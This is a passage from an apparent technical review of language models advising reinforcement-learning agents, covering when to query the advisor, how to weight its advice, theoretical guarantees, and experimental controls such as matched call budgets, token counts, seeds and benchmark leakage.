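The experiment is a better test of advice that lacks knowledge than of advice that is false. Random actions give the learner no guidance, but they do not steer it away from the solution, and they sometimes succeed by chance. A rule to turn away whenever the door is straight ahead would be more harmful. Kadkol and Wong came closer to testing harmful advice when they hand-wrote three programs of different quality and used them with the copying method. The worst program reacted only to the square directly ahead and could try the door before fetching the key. On UnlockPickup, its learners levelled off at a return of about 0.1, while learners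 with the two better programs started between 0.3 and 0.4 and kept improving. Kadkol and Wong did not report testing value warmstart with these programs.

The advice also needed more human help than the paper's phrase "effectively no human cost" suggests. Kadkol and Wong ran each program Claude wrote and watched what it did. If it failed, walked in loops or alternated between the same few actions, they described the problem in words and asked for a new version. The simplest task needed no corrections, but the hardest, in which an object also blocks the door, needed about six rounds. In effect, a person acted as the critic, a role Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of, partly because it takes too much of their time and partly because a person who knows the answer can give it away in the corrections.

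## Deciding when to ask and how much weight to give the answer

Kadkol and Wong's learners took an advised action on a shrinking share of steps, whether or not they needed help on those steps. This is reasonable when the advice comes from a finished program that takes almost no time or money to run. But each call to a language model takes time and money, and some of the answers make the learner worse. A learner that can consult its advisor during training therefore has to decide when to ask and how far to trust the answer. Researchers had studied both decisions long before language models could give advice.

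### Spending a limited budget

In the experiments of Torrey and Taylor, the teacher was an agent that had already learned the task. It could see the student's situation and actions but nothing inside the student's program, and it could suggest an action only a fixed number of times. They compared four rules for spending this budget:

- Early advising: give advice in every state until the budget runs out.
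- Importance advising: give advice only where the choice of action matters enough.
- Mistake correcting: have the student announce its action, and give advice only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
- Predictive advising: do the same, but predict the student's action from its past behaviour.

The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst action, according to the teacher's own action values:

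I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

When the DoorKey learner faces the key, 12 actions from the goal and with γ at 0.9, its actions are worth between 0.25 and 0.31, so the importance is 0.06. For a learner beside lava with the goal 11 steps away, walking on is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and stepping into the lava is worth 0, so the importance is 0.35. A teacher with a threshold of 0.1 would give advice beside the lava but not at the key.

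In Pac-Man, the teachers could make 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and the students trained for 1,000 games. Mistake correcting worked best. Importance advising was slightly but consistently better than early advising, which gave no significant benefit to the students with the most to learn. Predictive advising depended on accurate predictions. It matched mistake correcting in one teacher-student pairing, where 79% of the predictions were right, and fell slightly below importance advising in another, where 61% were right.

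Even mediocre teachers that averaged about 2,600 points improved students capable of 3,800, and the students later overtook them. But the advice helped only under the two rules that target mistakes, because in other states it mostly matched what the better students would have done anyway. None of the teachers did harm, though Torrey and Taylor did not test deliberately wrong advice.

A language model has no table of action values from which to calculate importance. The learner could use its own values, but they all start out equal, so every state would have an importance of zero and the learner would not ask early on, when it most needs help. Torrey and Taylor took their measure from Clouse's earlier work, which calculated the gap from the student's values and treated a small gap as a sign of low confidence and therefore a reason to ask. When the gap is calculated from the teacher's values,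 a small gap is instead a reason not to give advice.

### Estimating how often the advisor is right

*Policy Shaping* addresses the question of trust. A teacher watches the learner and labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". Earlier methods turned these labels into rewards, which forced the researcher to choose how many points a "right" was worth. The new method, called Advise, treats each label as evidence about which action is best. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let D be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is good is

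C^D ÷ (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

With D = 3 and C = 0.8, this is 0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 0.008), or 0.985. With C = 0.55 it is only 0.646, and the teacher would need a lead of 21 votes to reach 0.985. At C = 0.5 the labels are no better than coin flips, and the result is 0.5 for any number of votes.

The learner multiplies this probability by its own estimate that the action is best, does the same for the other actions, and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose it gives "left" a probability of 0.3 and "forward" 0.7. Left has three votes from a teacher with C = 0.8, which give it a probability of about 0.985 based on the advice alone. Forward has no votes, so its probability from advice is 0.5. The products are 0.295 and 0.35, so the probability of going left rises to 46%. If experience later reduces the learner's own estimate for left to 0.01, the same three votes raise it only to about 2%. The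 advice loses influence as the learner becomes more certain, without a schedule for reducing its weight.

The tests used small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher, so the researchers could set the teacher's reliability exactly. The table gives the Pac-Man results over 300 episodes. A score of zero means the agent did as well as a learner without feedback, and a negative score means it did worse.

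| Method | Labels always right | 80% right, on half of all actions | 55% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Labels as a bonus when choosing actions | 0.58 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| Labels as extra reward | 0.54 | 0.17 | −0.47 |
| Control passed between teacher and learner | 0.34 | −0.18 | −2.87 |

Only Advise was almost unharmed by poor advice, though it was not always the best method. It had the advantage of receiving the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect labels. When the researchers gave Advise a C of 0.55 for a teacher that was right 80% of the time, it learned barely faster than an unaided learner. Setting C to 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but it is risky in general because the formula then treats a single vote as certain.

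Cederborg, Grover and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, assuming a C of 0.7. On one board, learners averaged 354 points without a teacher, 372 with a simulated teacher and 413 with human teachers. The simulated teacher had learned a single winning strategy and marked other good moves as wrong. A language model that judges every move against its own plan would probably make the same mistake.

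### One model asked three times

The formula multiplies the evidence from each label, which is justified only if the errors are independent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is an approximation, because a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again.

The problem is much worse with a language model. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and always repeats its answer when asked again. Three votes for an action then contain no more information than one, so the action is good with probability 0.8, but the formula gives 0.985. The learner is misled in one case in five, 13 times as often as the formula predicts. After ten votes, the formula gives odds of about a million to one that the action is good, while the true odds are still four to one.

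Real models vary their answers somewhat, but, as with Eureka's candidates, a fact missing from the prompt can make every answer wrong. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) notes that repeated calls on one prompt tend to reproduce a single error, so its statistics treat a group of related calls as one observation. The same correction would make policy shaping safer by counting three matching answers from one model as one vote. Votes from different models should get more weight, but not full weight if the models received the same incomplete description.

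A single C also does not show where the model fails. An advisor that is always right about keys and always wrong about doors can have the same average accuracy as one that makes occasional mistakes everywhere. The learner would have to estimate reliability separately for different kinds of situation, which requires it to sometimes find out whether the advice was right.

### Fading and measured uncertainty

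Fading avoids the need to estimate reliability. Zhou, Hu and colleagues, in *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call their version LLM4Teach. The learner minimises

ordinary training loss + λ × distance between the teacher's policy and the learner's

The language model supplies the teacher's policy as a probability for each action. When λ is large, the learner mainly imitates the teacher. As λ falls during training, the task reward becomes the main influence. The method resembles the soft constraints of Maclin and colleagues, in which the penalty for going against advice also decayed.

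*Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) notes a practical weakness of LLM4Teach, which queries the model once for each possible action to get these probabilities. DoorKey has seven actions, so a run of nearly two million decisions could need over 13 million calls if the learner did not store and reuse the answers.

Reducing λ on a fixed schedule also ignores which state the learner is in. If the learner first gets through the door late in training, λ may already be small, so it gets little help in an unfamiliar room. Policy shaping avoids this problem because the balance depends on how sure the learner is in each state. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan et al.) is closer to policy shaping in this respect. It treats the model's action probabilities as a prior, a starting belief that experience revises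 by Bayesian inference. It reports that this method needed over 90% fewer samples in offline learning, where the learner trains on recorded data.

Another option is to let the advisor's own uncertainty set the weight. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, combine the two sets of action probabilities as

(1 − H) × advisor's probabilities + H × learner's probabilities

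H is the entropy of the advice, which measures how evenly the advice spreads probability over the actions. H is 0 if one action gets all the probability and 1 if all actions get the same probability.

To measure H, they run the same question through the model several times, each time switching off a random tenth of its units, and average the results. Suppose one pass gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the next gives 0.1 and 0.9. Each pass looks fairly confident by itself, with an entropy of 0.47, which would give the advice a weight of 0.53. But the average is 0.5 for each action, so the entropy is 1 and the advice gets no weight. The method catches errors when the passes disagree, but if they all make the same mistake, H stays low and the wrong advice keeps its influence.

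They tested this in a small UnlockPickup grid over 3,040 episodes. The advisor was BERT, an older, fairly small language model, which they had trained on 21,500 states labelled with the correct action. It was right about 90% of the time. The table gives the area under each learning curve, which is larger if the agent earns more reward or earns it sooner.

| How the learner used the advice | Area under the curve |
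|---|---|
| Weighted by entropy, averaged over several passes | 4,319 |
| Weighted by entropy, single pass | 4,240 |
| Weight falling steadily from 1 to 0 | 2,978 |
| No advice | 938 |

Averaging several passes increased the area by less than 2%. Every run used the same seed, so a gap that small could easily be chance. The averaged entropy was above 0.5 for 80% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% for a single pass, which is also a small improvement.

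The large gap between entropy weighting and steady fading does not show that the learner learned more under entropy weighting. The agents acted on the combined probabilities, so the reward in the table includes what the advice earned for them. The advisor had no influence by the end of steady fading, so the late results there show what the learner could do alone. Under entropy weighting, a confident advisor with 90% accuracy still determined many of the actions, so those results show only that the learner and advisor performed well together. To measure what the learner had learned, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison would have had to switch off the advice and test the learner by itself.

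### Learning when a question is worth its price

None of these weighting methods reduces the number of calls. In When2Ask, which Hu and colleagues published in 2023, the agent learns from experience when to ask. At each moment it can continue with its current instructions or request new ones from the language model. It must ask many unnecessary questions before it can learn that they were unnecessary. *WhatWhen2Ask*, a thesis, adds a choice of advisor. Its agent uses a deep Q-network to plan its own actions and, depending on its confidence and the cost, consults either BLIP-2, an openly available model, or GPT-4o.

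Confidence alone is a poor guide to when to ask. Shihab and colleagues point out that a learner in an unfamiliar state needs no advice if every plausible estimate favours the same action. In a familiar state, a small change in the estimates may be enough to change the best choice. Their method therefore estimates how much an answer would improve the learner's decision, and it does so before making the call:

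1. The learner chooses the action it would take without help.
2. A small predictive model, trained on earlier answers, estimates the probability of each possible answer, including one that the program cannot read.
3. For each possible answer, the program works out what the learner would actually do, which may be to reject the advice, and estimates the resulting return.
4. It averages these returns and subtracts the return expected without asking. The difference is the estimated gain.
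5. It subtracts a safety margin β for errors in the estimate, and calls the language model only if the remainder is at least the price of the call and the budget allows it.
6. If it makes the call, a separate test decides whether the learner follows the answer.

Suppose the learner's own action has an expected return of 0.50. The model will probably answer "forward" (probability 0.7), which is worth 0.60. It may answer "left" (0.2), worth 0.40, or something unreadable (0.1). The learner would reject "left" and keep its own action, so the estimated gain is

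0.7 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.07

With a margin of 0.02 and a call penalty of 0.04, the call is worth making. If the program had assumed that the learner would obey every answer, it would have used 0.40 for "left", calculated a gain of 0.05, and not asked. In a simulation with known best actions, valuing the learner's decision instead of the raw answer reduced the share of wrong advice followed from 20.1% to 9.3%, with the same number of calls.

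### A separate test before obeying

The test in step 6 uses a range of plausible values for each action. The learner follows the advice only if it looks at least as good as its own choice and

lowest plausible value of the advised action ≥ highest plausible value of any action − ε

where ε is the loss the designer will tolerate. If the true values lie within the ranges, following the advice costs at most ε compared with the best action.

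For example, let ε be 0.25. If the advised action is worth between 0.45 and 0.65 and no action is worth more than 0.68, the advice passes, because 0.45 is above 0.68 − 0.25 = 0.43. Early in training, the ranges are wide. An advised action that could be worth anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9 fails even if it is the best one, because 0.2 is far below 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. The test therefore rejects good advice most often early in training, when the learner has the most to gain from it.

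Shihab and colleagues replaced half of a language model's valid answers with plausible wrong ones. Without the test, the learner followed all of them. With it, the learner followed about 47% of the wrong answers and 65% of the correct ones. But learners without the test earned slightly more on both tasks, by 0.022 and 0.026, because rejecting correct advice lost more than rejecting wrong advice saved. The balance could easily be different on a robot, where following one wrong answer may break something. With a stricter ε of 0.05, the test rejected all advice, so the program calculated no expected gain from asking and made no calls.

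### The value of an answer that can be reused

A price that is too high for one decision may be reasonable if the answer applies to many. Shihab and colleagues calculate that a call improves the learner's decisions, after subtracting its price, by at least

ηm(g − ε) − c

Here η is the probability of a usable answer, m is the number of times the learner can use it, g is how far the learner's own action falls short of the best one, ε is how far the advised action may fall short, and c is the price. Let η = 0.7, g = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and c = 0.1. An answer that serves ten times is worth

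0.7 × 10 × 0.04 − 0.1 = 0.18

and an answer that serves once is worth 0.028 − 0.1 = −0.072. With these numbers, a call pays for itself from the fourth use.

Reward code is the extreme case, since one answer can serve for millions of steps.

The formula makes two restrictive assumptions. It assumes that the learner's action does not change how often the same situation recurs, which is rarely true when the learner is moving through an environment. It also assumes that bad advice does no harm beyond the price of the call, because the learner detects it and falls back on its own action. If the learner does not detect a bad answer, each reuse adds to the harm. For example, if each use of a bad answer loses 0.1, ten uses of an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong lose 0.3 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.3 on average, which lowers the value of the call from 0.18 to −0.12.

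### Seventy-five calls instead of thousands

Shihab and colleagues tested the whole method on two BabyAI tasks, GoToObj and GoToLocal, in which a learner in a grid world must go to an object named in an instruction. The advisors were two small versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each learner trained for 60 episodes and could call its advisor up to 60 times per episode. The table gives averages over 20 seeds with the smaller advisor.

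| When the learner asked | GoToObj return | Calls | GoToLocal return | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always, within the budget | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When the estimated gain exceeded the price | 0.117 | 139 | 0.107 | 156 |
| The same, with a safety margin | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Always asking was worse than never asking on both tasks, even with the larger advisor. The advisors often suggested actions that were not the best, and their answers replaced the learner's own choices at almost every step, although the learner was improving by itself. Asking only when uncertain avoided most of this harm but was no better than never asking.

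On GoToObj, the full method improved the return by 0.029 with the smaller advisor (75 calls) and by 0.030 with the larger one (82 calls). The 95% intervals extend about half the size of the gain in each direction, so the improvement is probably real. On GoToLocal, neither advisor improved the return. The learner still made 59 to 65 calls there, so the method failed to detect that the advice was useless.

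The returns are also low throughout, because 60 episodes are too few to master either task. In a longer run on GoToObj, the advantage had shrunk to 0.016 by episode 500 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The advice gave the learner a head start, and a simple schedule that placed the same number of calls early in training did about as well.

When Shihab and colleagues raised the penalty for each call from 0 to 0.01 on GoToObj, the average number of calls fell from 4.16 per episode to 0.56, as intended. At 0.05, the learner stopped asking altogether. Users of the method can therefore control how often the learner asks by adjusting the penalty, but they have to choose a value that reflects the actual cost of a call.

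### A guarantee that prevents every call

The safety margin β comes with a theorem. If β is at least as large as the error in the estimated gain at every decision, the program never makes a call that is expected to cost more than it is worth. Compared with a rule that knows the true gains, its total loss is at most twice the sum of the margins. (The rule considers each call separately, so it may still spend a call that would have been more useful later.)

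In practice, the margin that satisfies the theorem was 2.14. The return on these tasks cannot exceed 1, so no answer could be worth that much, and the learner never asked. The guarantee held only because the learner behaved exactly as it would have without an advisor.

The margin is so large because it has to allow for the worst possible luck in measuring the true gain. To measure it, Shihab and colleagues copied the simulator at selected moments, sampled answers from the advisor, and compared what followed with and without the advice. Most of the margin comes from the term

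H × √(2 ln(2n ÷ δ) ÷ J)

where H is the range of possible returns, n is the number of moments tested, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and J is the number of independent answers at each moment. With H = 1, n = 48, δ = 0.1 and J = 3, this gives 2.14. Reducing it to 0.03, about the size of the gain on GoToObj, would take roughly 15,000 independent answers at each moment. Since a language model tends to repeat its errors, even 15,000 calls might not supply them.

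The margin that produced the useful results was about 0.002. Shihab and colleagues set it from the errors they had observed, aiming to cover 90% of cases. In one check it covered 97% of all cases, but most of these were trivial because the advisor recommended the action the learner would have taken anyway. In a later check limited to cases with a positive estimated gain, it covered only 47%. Fitting a separate margin for those cases raised coverage to 85%, still short of the target, without measurably changing the return. The procedure also needs a simulator that can restart from the same moment, which a physical robot cannot do.

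Their guarantee for the learner's overall performance has a further condition. Advice changes which states the learner visits and therefore what data it learns from, so a proof that the learner does well alone may no longer apply. They examined this on a small chain of states. Over T steps, the total shortfall from the learner's own decisions grew roughly as T^0.72 without advice and T^0.98 with it. Doubling the training time multiplied the shortfall by about 1.65 without advice and by almost 2 with it. The final returns were nearly the same, but the learner's own choices improved more slowly while it had help.

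### What theory promises for untrusted advice

In *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, Golowich and Moitra (2021) ask what a learner can gain from predictions that may be wrong. The advice is a prediction of each action's value in each state under the best policy. They measure success by *regret*, the total reward a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start.

Golowich and Moitra prove two regret bounds for a single algorithm. With any predictions, even malicious ones, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If the predictions meet a condition called *distillation*, which they describe as reasonably weak, the bound improves because it depends on the number of state-action pairs where the predictions are grossly wrong instead of the total number of pairs.

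Bounds of this kind often grow with the square root of the number of pairs. If a task has 10,000 pairs and the predictions are grossly wrong for 100 of them, counting only those 100 makes such a bound ten times smaller. Pairs with small errors are not counted.

The first result offers the kind of protection that a learner with a language model needs, because it holds even when no one knows how reliable the advisor is. But like the guarantee of Toro Icarte and colleagues, it applies only in the long run.

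It is much less clear that a language model could meet the conditions for the second result. Language models usually supply actions, plans or code, and an instruction such as "pick up the key" does not give a value for each of the seven actions. The nearest equivalent in the work on language models is Kadkol and Wong's value warmstart. But its predictions can be far below the best policy's return, and it gives every action in a state the same value, so it cannot show which action is best.

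The number of gross errors is also a problem, because one mistake about how a task works can affect a large share of its states rather than a few unusual ones. A model that fails to account for the need for a key would undervalue picking it up in every layout and from every position where the learner could do so. On a task small enough to calculate the true values, a researcher could compare a language model's predictions with them and count the gross errors.

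## Testing whether the advice caused the gain

In the GoToObj experiments of Shihab and colleagues, a learner that chose when to call its advisor earned more reward than one that never called. Learners that made the same number of calls early in training did about as well, so the gain may not have come from choosing good moments. A comparison with an unaided learner shows only that something in the advised set-up helped. To find out what, researchers need controls, which are further runs that hold one of the other possible causes equal.

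| What else could explain the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| Any calls would have helped, whatever their timing | The same number of calls, at random moments or all early |
| More attempts at writing the advice | The same number of candidates, with less feedback or none |
| More computing by the language model | The same number of tokens |
| More training | The same total number of episodes |
| A better prompt | The same instructions in both conditions |
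| Extra information or bonuses, whatever the advice | The same information and bonuses, without a language model |
| The advisor earns the reward, not the learner | The advice run by itself, and the learner tested without it |
| A lucky reward function or a lucky seed | Several reward functions, each trained with several seeds |
| The model has already seen the benchmark | New tasks, or old tasks with changed names |

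### The same calls at other moments

Shihab and colleagues first recorded how many calls their method made, then gave other learners the same budget. One group made its calls at random moments and another made them as early as possible. The table shows how much more return their method earned than each group, over 20 seeds, with 95% intervals.

| Task and size of advisor | Calls | Gain over random moments | Gain over early calls |
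|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj, 1.5 billion parameters | 87.2 | 0.019 ± 0.018 | 0.010 ± 0.018 |
| GoToObj, 7 billion | 100.5 | 0.003 ± 0.017 | 0.009 ± 0.017 |
| GoToLocal, 1.5 billion | 59.9 | −0.014 ± 0.023 | 0.001 ± 0.022 |
| GoToLocal, 7 billion | 55.4 | −0.012 ± 0.024 | −0.003 ± 0.018 |

Choosing when to give advice beat random timing in one setting out of four and never clearly beat the early schedule. The one success is doubtful. It is one of 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 will look significant by chance. Shihab and colleagues allowed for this with Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. They report that the difference passes, but its interval only just excludes zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04.

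The gain over never asking therefore seems to come from making a modest number of calls on a task where advice helps. The method still has one practical advantage because nobody has to choose the number of calls in advance. When Shihab and colleagues picked the best fixed number on four tasks and used it on a fifth, the learner fell short of that task's best schedule by 0.0078 on average. Their method fell short by at most 0.0017. These differences are tiny and reported without uncertainty ranges.

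### The same number of attempts

Wang and colleagues' repair loop can write four reward functions, so it has more chances to succeed than a single attempt. To measure how much the extra chances help, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 write three reward functions independently. They gave each a probe run of 500 episodes and trained fully on the best. This takes as many episodes as three rounds of repair.

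| Task | One attempt | Best of three | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 58.3% | 92.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 31.2% | 60.1% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 15.8% | 24.3% | 24.3% |

A simple probability calculation nearly predicts the first two results in the middle column. Suppose every reward function either works perfectly or fails completely, and the probe runs always identify one that works. If 58.3% of functions work on DoorKey, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.417³, or 93%. For KeyCorridor, it is 1 − 0.688³, or 67%. Most of the gain on DoorKey therefore requires only three tries and a way to compare them, without diagnosis. On KeyCorridor, repair beat selection by 26.6 points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to 54.8.

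A stricter control also matched the number of calls. Haiku wrote two reward functions, and the one that did better in a probe run became the starting point for two revisions, for which Haiku saw the numerical results but no warnings. The control used four probe runs of 375 episodes each, and its total calls and episodes equalled the repair loop's maximum. Both methods used the same detailed prompt. The control averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the repair loop. Neither difference is clear over ten seeds, but these results give no sign that the warnings helped more than an extra candidate did.

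By contrast, revision did appear to help in Ma and colleagues' work. Two rounds of Eureka with 16 candidates each produced better rewards on both sets of robot tasks than 32 candidates written all at once. One possible reason is that Eureka's feedback is richer, since it includes the value of each part of the reward throughout training. A language model can infer from a 10% success rate that something is wrong, but a term that stays flat also suggests which part of the reward to revise.

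### The same number of tokens

Methods that generate the same number of candidate programs can still use different amounts of computing. A request to revise a program has to include the program, and often several earlier ones, so it is longer than a request to write one from scratch. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.

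One study analysed 600 logged runs in which three search methods used GPT-5-mini to repeatedly revise their best programs for five tasks, such as scheduling transactions and packing circles into a square. For comparison, the same model wrote 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone. Each revision used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and each independent program used between 4,000 and 6,000. On average, 100 revisions used as many tokens as about 570 independent programs.

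With the same number of tokens, revising programs beat writing independent ones by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and by 23% to 28% in the other three. Those three all involved the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. On that problem, revising a good arrangement keeps improving it, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt was almost as good. These margins are probably somewhat low, because the comparison ended when the independent programs ran out, while the revised programs were still improving.

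The largest apparent gain came from a loophole in the scoring program. On the scheduling task, one method's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent program, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, which the scoring program accepted. After Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, the ratio fell to 1.02. A search over reward functions has the same weakness if its fitness function has a loophole, so researchers need to inspect the winning policy before comparing scores.

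None of these tasks involves reinforcement learning, where tokens are often the smaller expense. Wang and colleagues' comparison of three language models used 466 requests and cost an estimated $9.49, about 2 cents per request. Each reward function then had to be tested in hundreds or thousands of training episodes. If training is the main expense, a fair comparison gives each method the same number of candidates and training episodes. Tokens matter more for methods that show the model a long history. For example, Gao and colleagues' tree search probably used more tokens than Eureka to produce the same number of candidates, 80.

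### Training, prompts and extra information

Probe runs add training episodes, and sometimes the extra training explains the whole gain. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, unaided learners averaged a return of 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. Wang and colleagues' original repair loop reached 525 using 1,600 episodes in total, which beats the shorter unaided runs but falls well below the unaided runs of equal length.

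The same control gave a different result on the grid tasks. When Wang and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 4,500 episodes, the success rate with single-attempt rewards barely changed on DoorKey, from 58.3% to 57.9%. On KeyCorridor it rose from 31.2% to 54.8%, more than two fifths of the gain from repair. Unaided learners reached only 12.9% on KeyCorridor even with the longer training, so the extra episodes mainly helped learners that already had some useful reward to learn from.

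The prompt mattered even more. In the main experiments, the repair loop's prompt contained a list of common mistakes that the single-attempt prompt lacked. Repair appeared to add 39.3 points on DoorKey and 55.5 on KeyCorridor. In a later comparison, both conditions had the same full interface description, list of checks, first reward function and training seed. With Haiku, the difference shrank to 15.4 points on DoorKey and became −5.6 on KeyCorridor.

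An advised learner may also receive information that the unaided one lacks. Du and colleagues gave their learners the same English descriptions of Crafter that the language model received. The descriptions helped every method they tried, including those without a language model. If the advised learners alone had received them, some of the gain attributed to the language model's goals would have come from the descriptions.

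One comparison group controlled for the effect of the bonuses themselves. Its agents earned a reward for achieving any goal that the game's vocabulary could express, sensible or not. As in ELLM, each goal was rewarded only once per episode. These novelty-seeking agents did less than half as well as ELLM's, even though their rewards were more reliable because a program checked each goal exactly. The language model's choice of goals is therefore the most likely cause of the difference.

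Finally, if a learner is still receiving advice when it is measured, its score may come from the advisor. Kadkol and Wong therefore also ran each damaged advice program by itself. A full check would also require switching off the advice before measuring the learner, which Shoaeinaeini and Harrison did not do when they compared weighting methods.

### Luck in the advice and luck in training

Two runs with the same prompt can differ because the language model wrote different reward functions, or because training went differently. If each run has both a new reward function and a new seed, as in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, the results mix the two. The total variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits into two parts:

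variance of the average results of the reward functions + average variance between training runs on the same function

Suppose one reward function gives success rates of 98%, 99% and 100% in three runs, and another gives 0%, 1% and 2%. Their averages are 99% and 1%, each 49 points from the overall average of 50%, so the variance between the functions is 49² = 2,401. The variance within each function is (1² + 0² + 1²) ÷ 3, or about 0.67, so nearly all of the variation comes from the reward function.

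On the 8×8 DoorKey grid, Wang and colleagues' results varied far more between reward functions than between seeds. The standard deviation was 0.3 points across ten training runs on one reward function with different seeds, and 47.5 points across single runs on ten reward functions with the same seed.

The difference matters when deciding what to repeat. Ten training runs on one function give an average with a standard error of 0.3 ÷ √10, or about 0.1 points, but this describes only one answer from the language model. An average over ten different functions has a standard error of about 47.5 ÷ √10, or 15 points, which better reflects the uncertainty about the advisor's quality.

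The figure of 0.3 may make training look more reliable than it is. A success rate can only vary that little if it is close to 0% or 100%, and a mediocre reward function could well give less consistent results. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained on five reward functions, using the same five seeds for each, for a total of 25 runs per task. They could then check whether some functions did better with every seed, or some seeds did better with every function.

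| Task | Share of variance from the reward function | From the seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 96.0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 50.2% | 0% | 49.8% |
| Reacher (a simulated arm) | 19.3% | 23.4% | 57.3% |
| Hopper | 7.3% | 30.1% | 62.6% |

The remainder includes cases where a function works only with certain seeds. On Hopper a better reward function could remove little of the variation, which fits the finding that longer training helped more than repair. But 25 runs are few, and only the DoorKey result is fairly clear. The 95% interval for the reward function's share is 66% to 100% on DoorKey and 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor.

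Such luck can also make a change to the method look like an improvement, as it may have in KeyCorridor. When Wang and colleagues removed a field that describes events in words, such as the opening of a door, success rose from 55.2% to 86.8% over five seeds. They suspect that the descriptions led Haiku to write overly specific rewards. But the standard method, which scored 55.2% in this test, had scored 86.7% in the main experiment. The five training seeds were among the original ten, so new answers from Haiku probably account for much of the drop. The rise after removing the field may therefore be only a return to the earlier level.

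### Whether the model has seen the benchmark

A language model may do well on a task because its training data included the task's code, published solutions or discussions of both. Researchers call this *leakage*. It makes the results a poor guide to how the method will do on a new task, though it doesn't matter to someone who just wants to solve DoorKey.

Ma and colleagues argue that leakage was unlikely for Eureka because both benchmarks became public around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. Their other results offer some support. Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and least on the hardest tasks, so GPT-4 was evidently not copying the human rewards there. They also invented a task in which a simulated hand spins a pen, and a policy trained in stages on a Eureka reward could spin it many times in a row.

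The argument from dates is weaker because a task can be older than the benchmark that contains it. For decades, programmers have written rewards for balancing a pole on a cart, so GPT-4 had surely seen examples. The argument is stronger for the two-handed tasks than for those with familiar walking robots.

For newer models it no longer works at all. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o and Chang and colleagues used Qwen3-Max on tasks from the same benchmark, years after its release. Ma and colleagues had also promised to publish their prompts and generated rewards, so a later model may have been trained on good answers as well as on the tasks. Comparisons between two methods that use the same model are less affected than comparisons with human designers, since both methods benefit from whatever the model has memorized. But if the model has memorized a good reward, its first attempt will already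 succeed, and the experiment will underestimate what a search could add on an unfamiliar task.

MiniGrid has the same problem, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their models had seen it. One test would be to change the names. When Corrêa and colleagues did this for planning problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse. A similar test for DoorKey could renumber the actions and explain the new numbers in the prompt. A model that still used 2 for "forward" would be relying on memory. Haiku's mistakes with action numbers suggest that its memory of MiniGrid was incomplete, but a stronger model might remember more.

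### Whether stronger models still need checking

If a stronger model always wrote a working reward function on the first attempt, probe runs and repairs would be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues tested this with the matched prompts described above, using ten pairs of runs for each of three models on two tasks.

| Language model | Task | One attempt | After repair | Difference in points | 95% interval |
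|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 15.4 | −5.5 to 43.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 | −40.3 to 30.5 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 8.8 | −0.3 to 26.7 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | 15.7 | 3.7 to 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 0.1 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | 15.2 | −25.1 to 51.9 |

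None of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The test had little chance of detecting a benefit, so this does not show that repair is useless. With Opus on KeyCorridor, repair raised success in four pairs and made no difference in six. If repair had no effect, each of the four changes would have been equally likely to go up or down, so the chance of all four going the same way is 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125. Multiplying by six to correct for the six comparisons gives 0.75, far above the 0.05 threshold, and larger gains in those four pairs would not have changed this.

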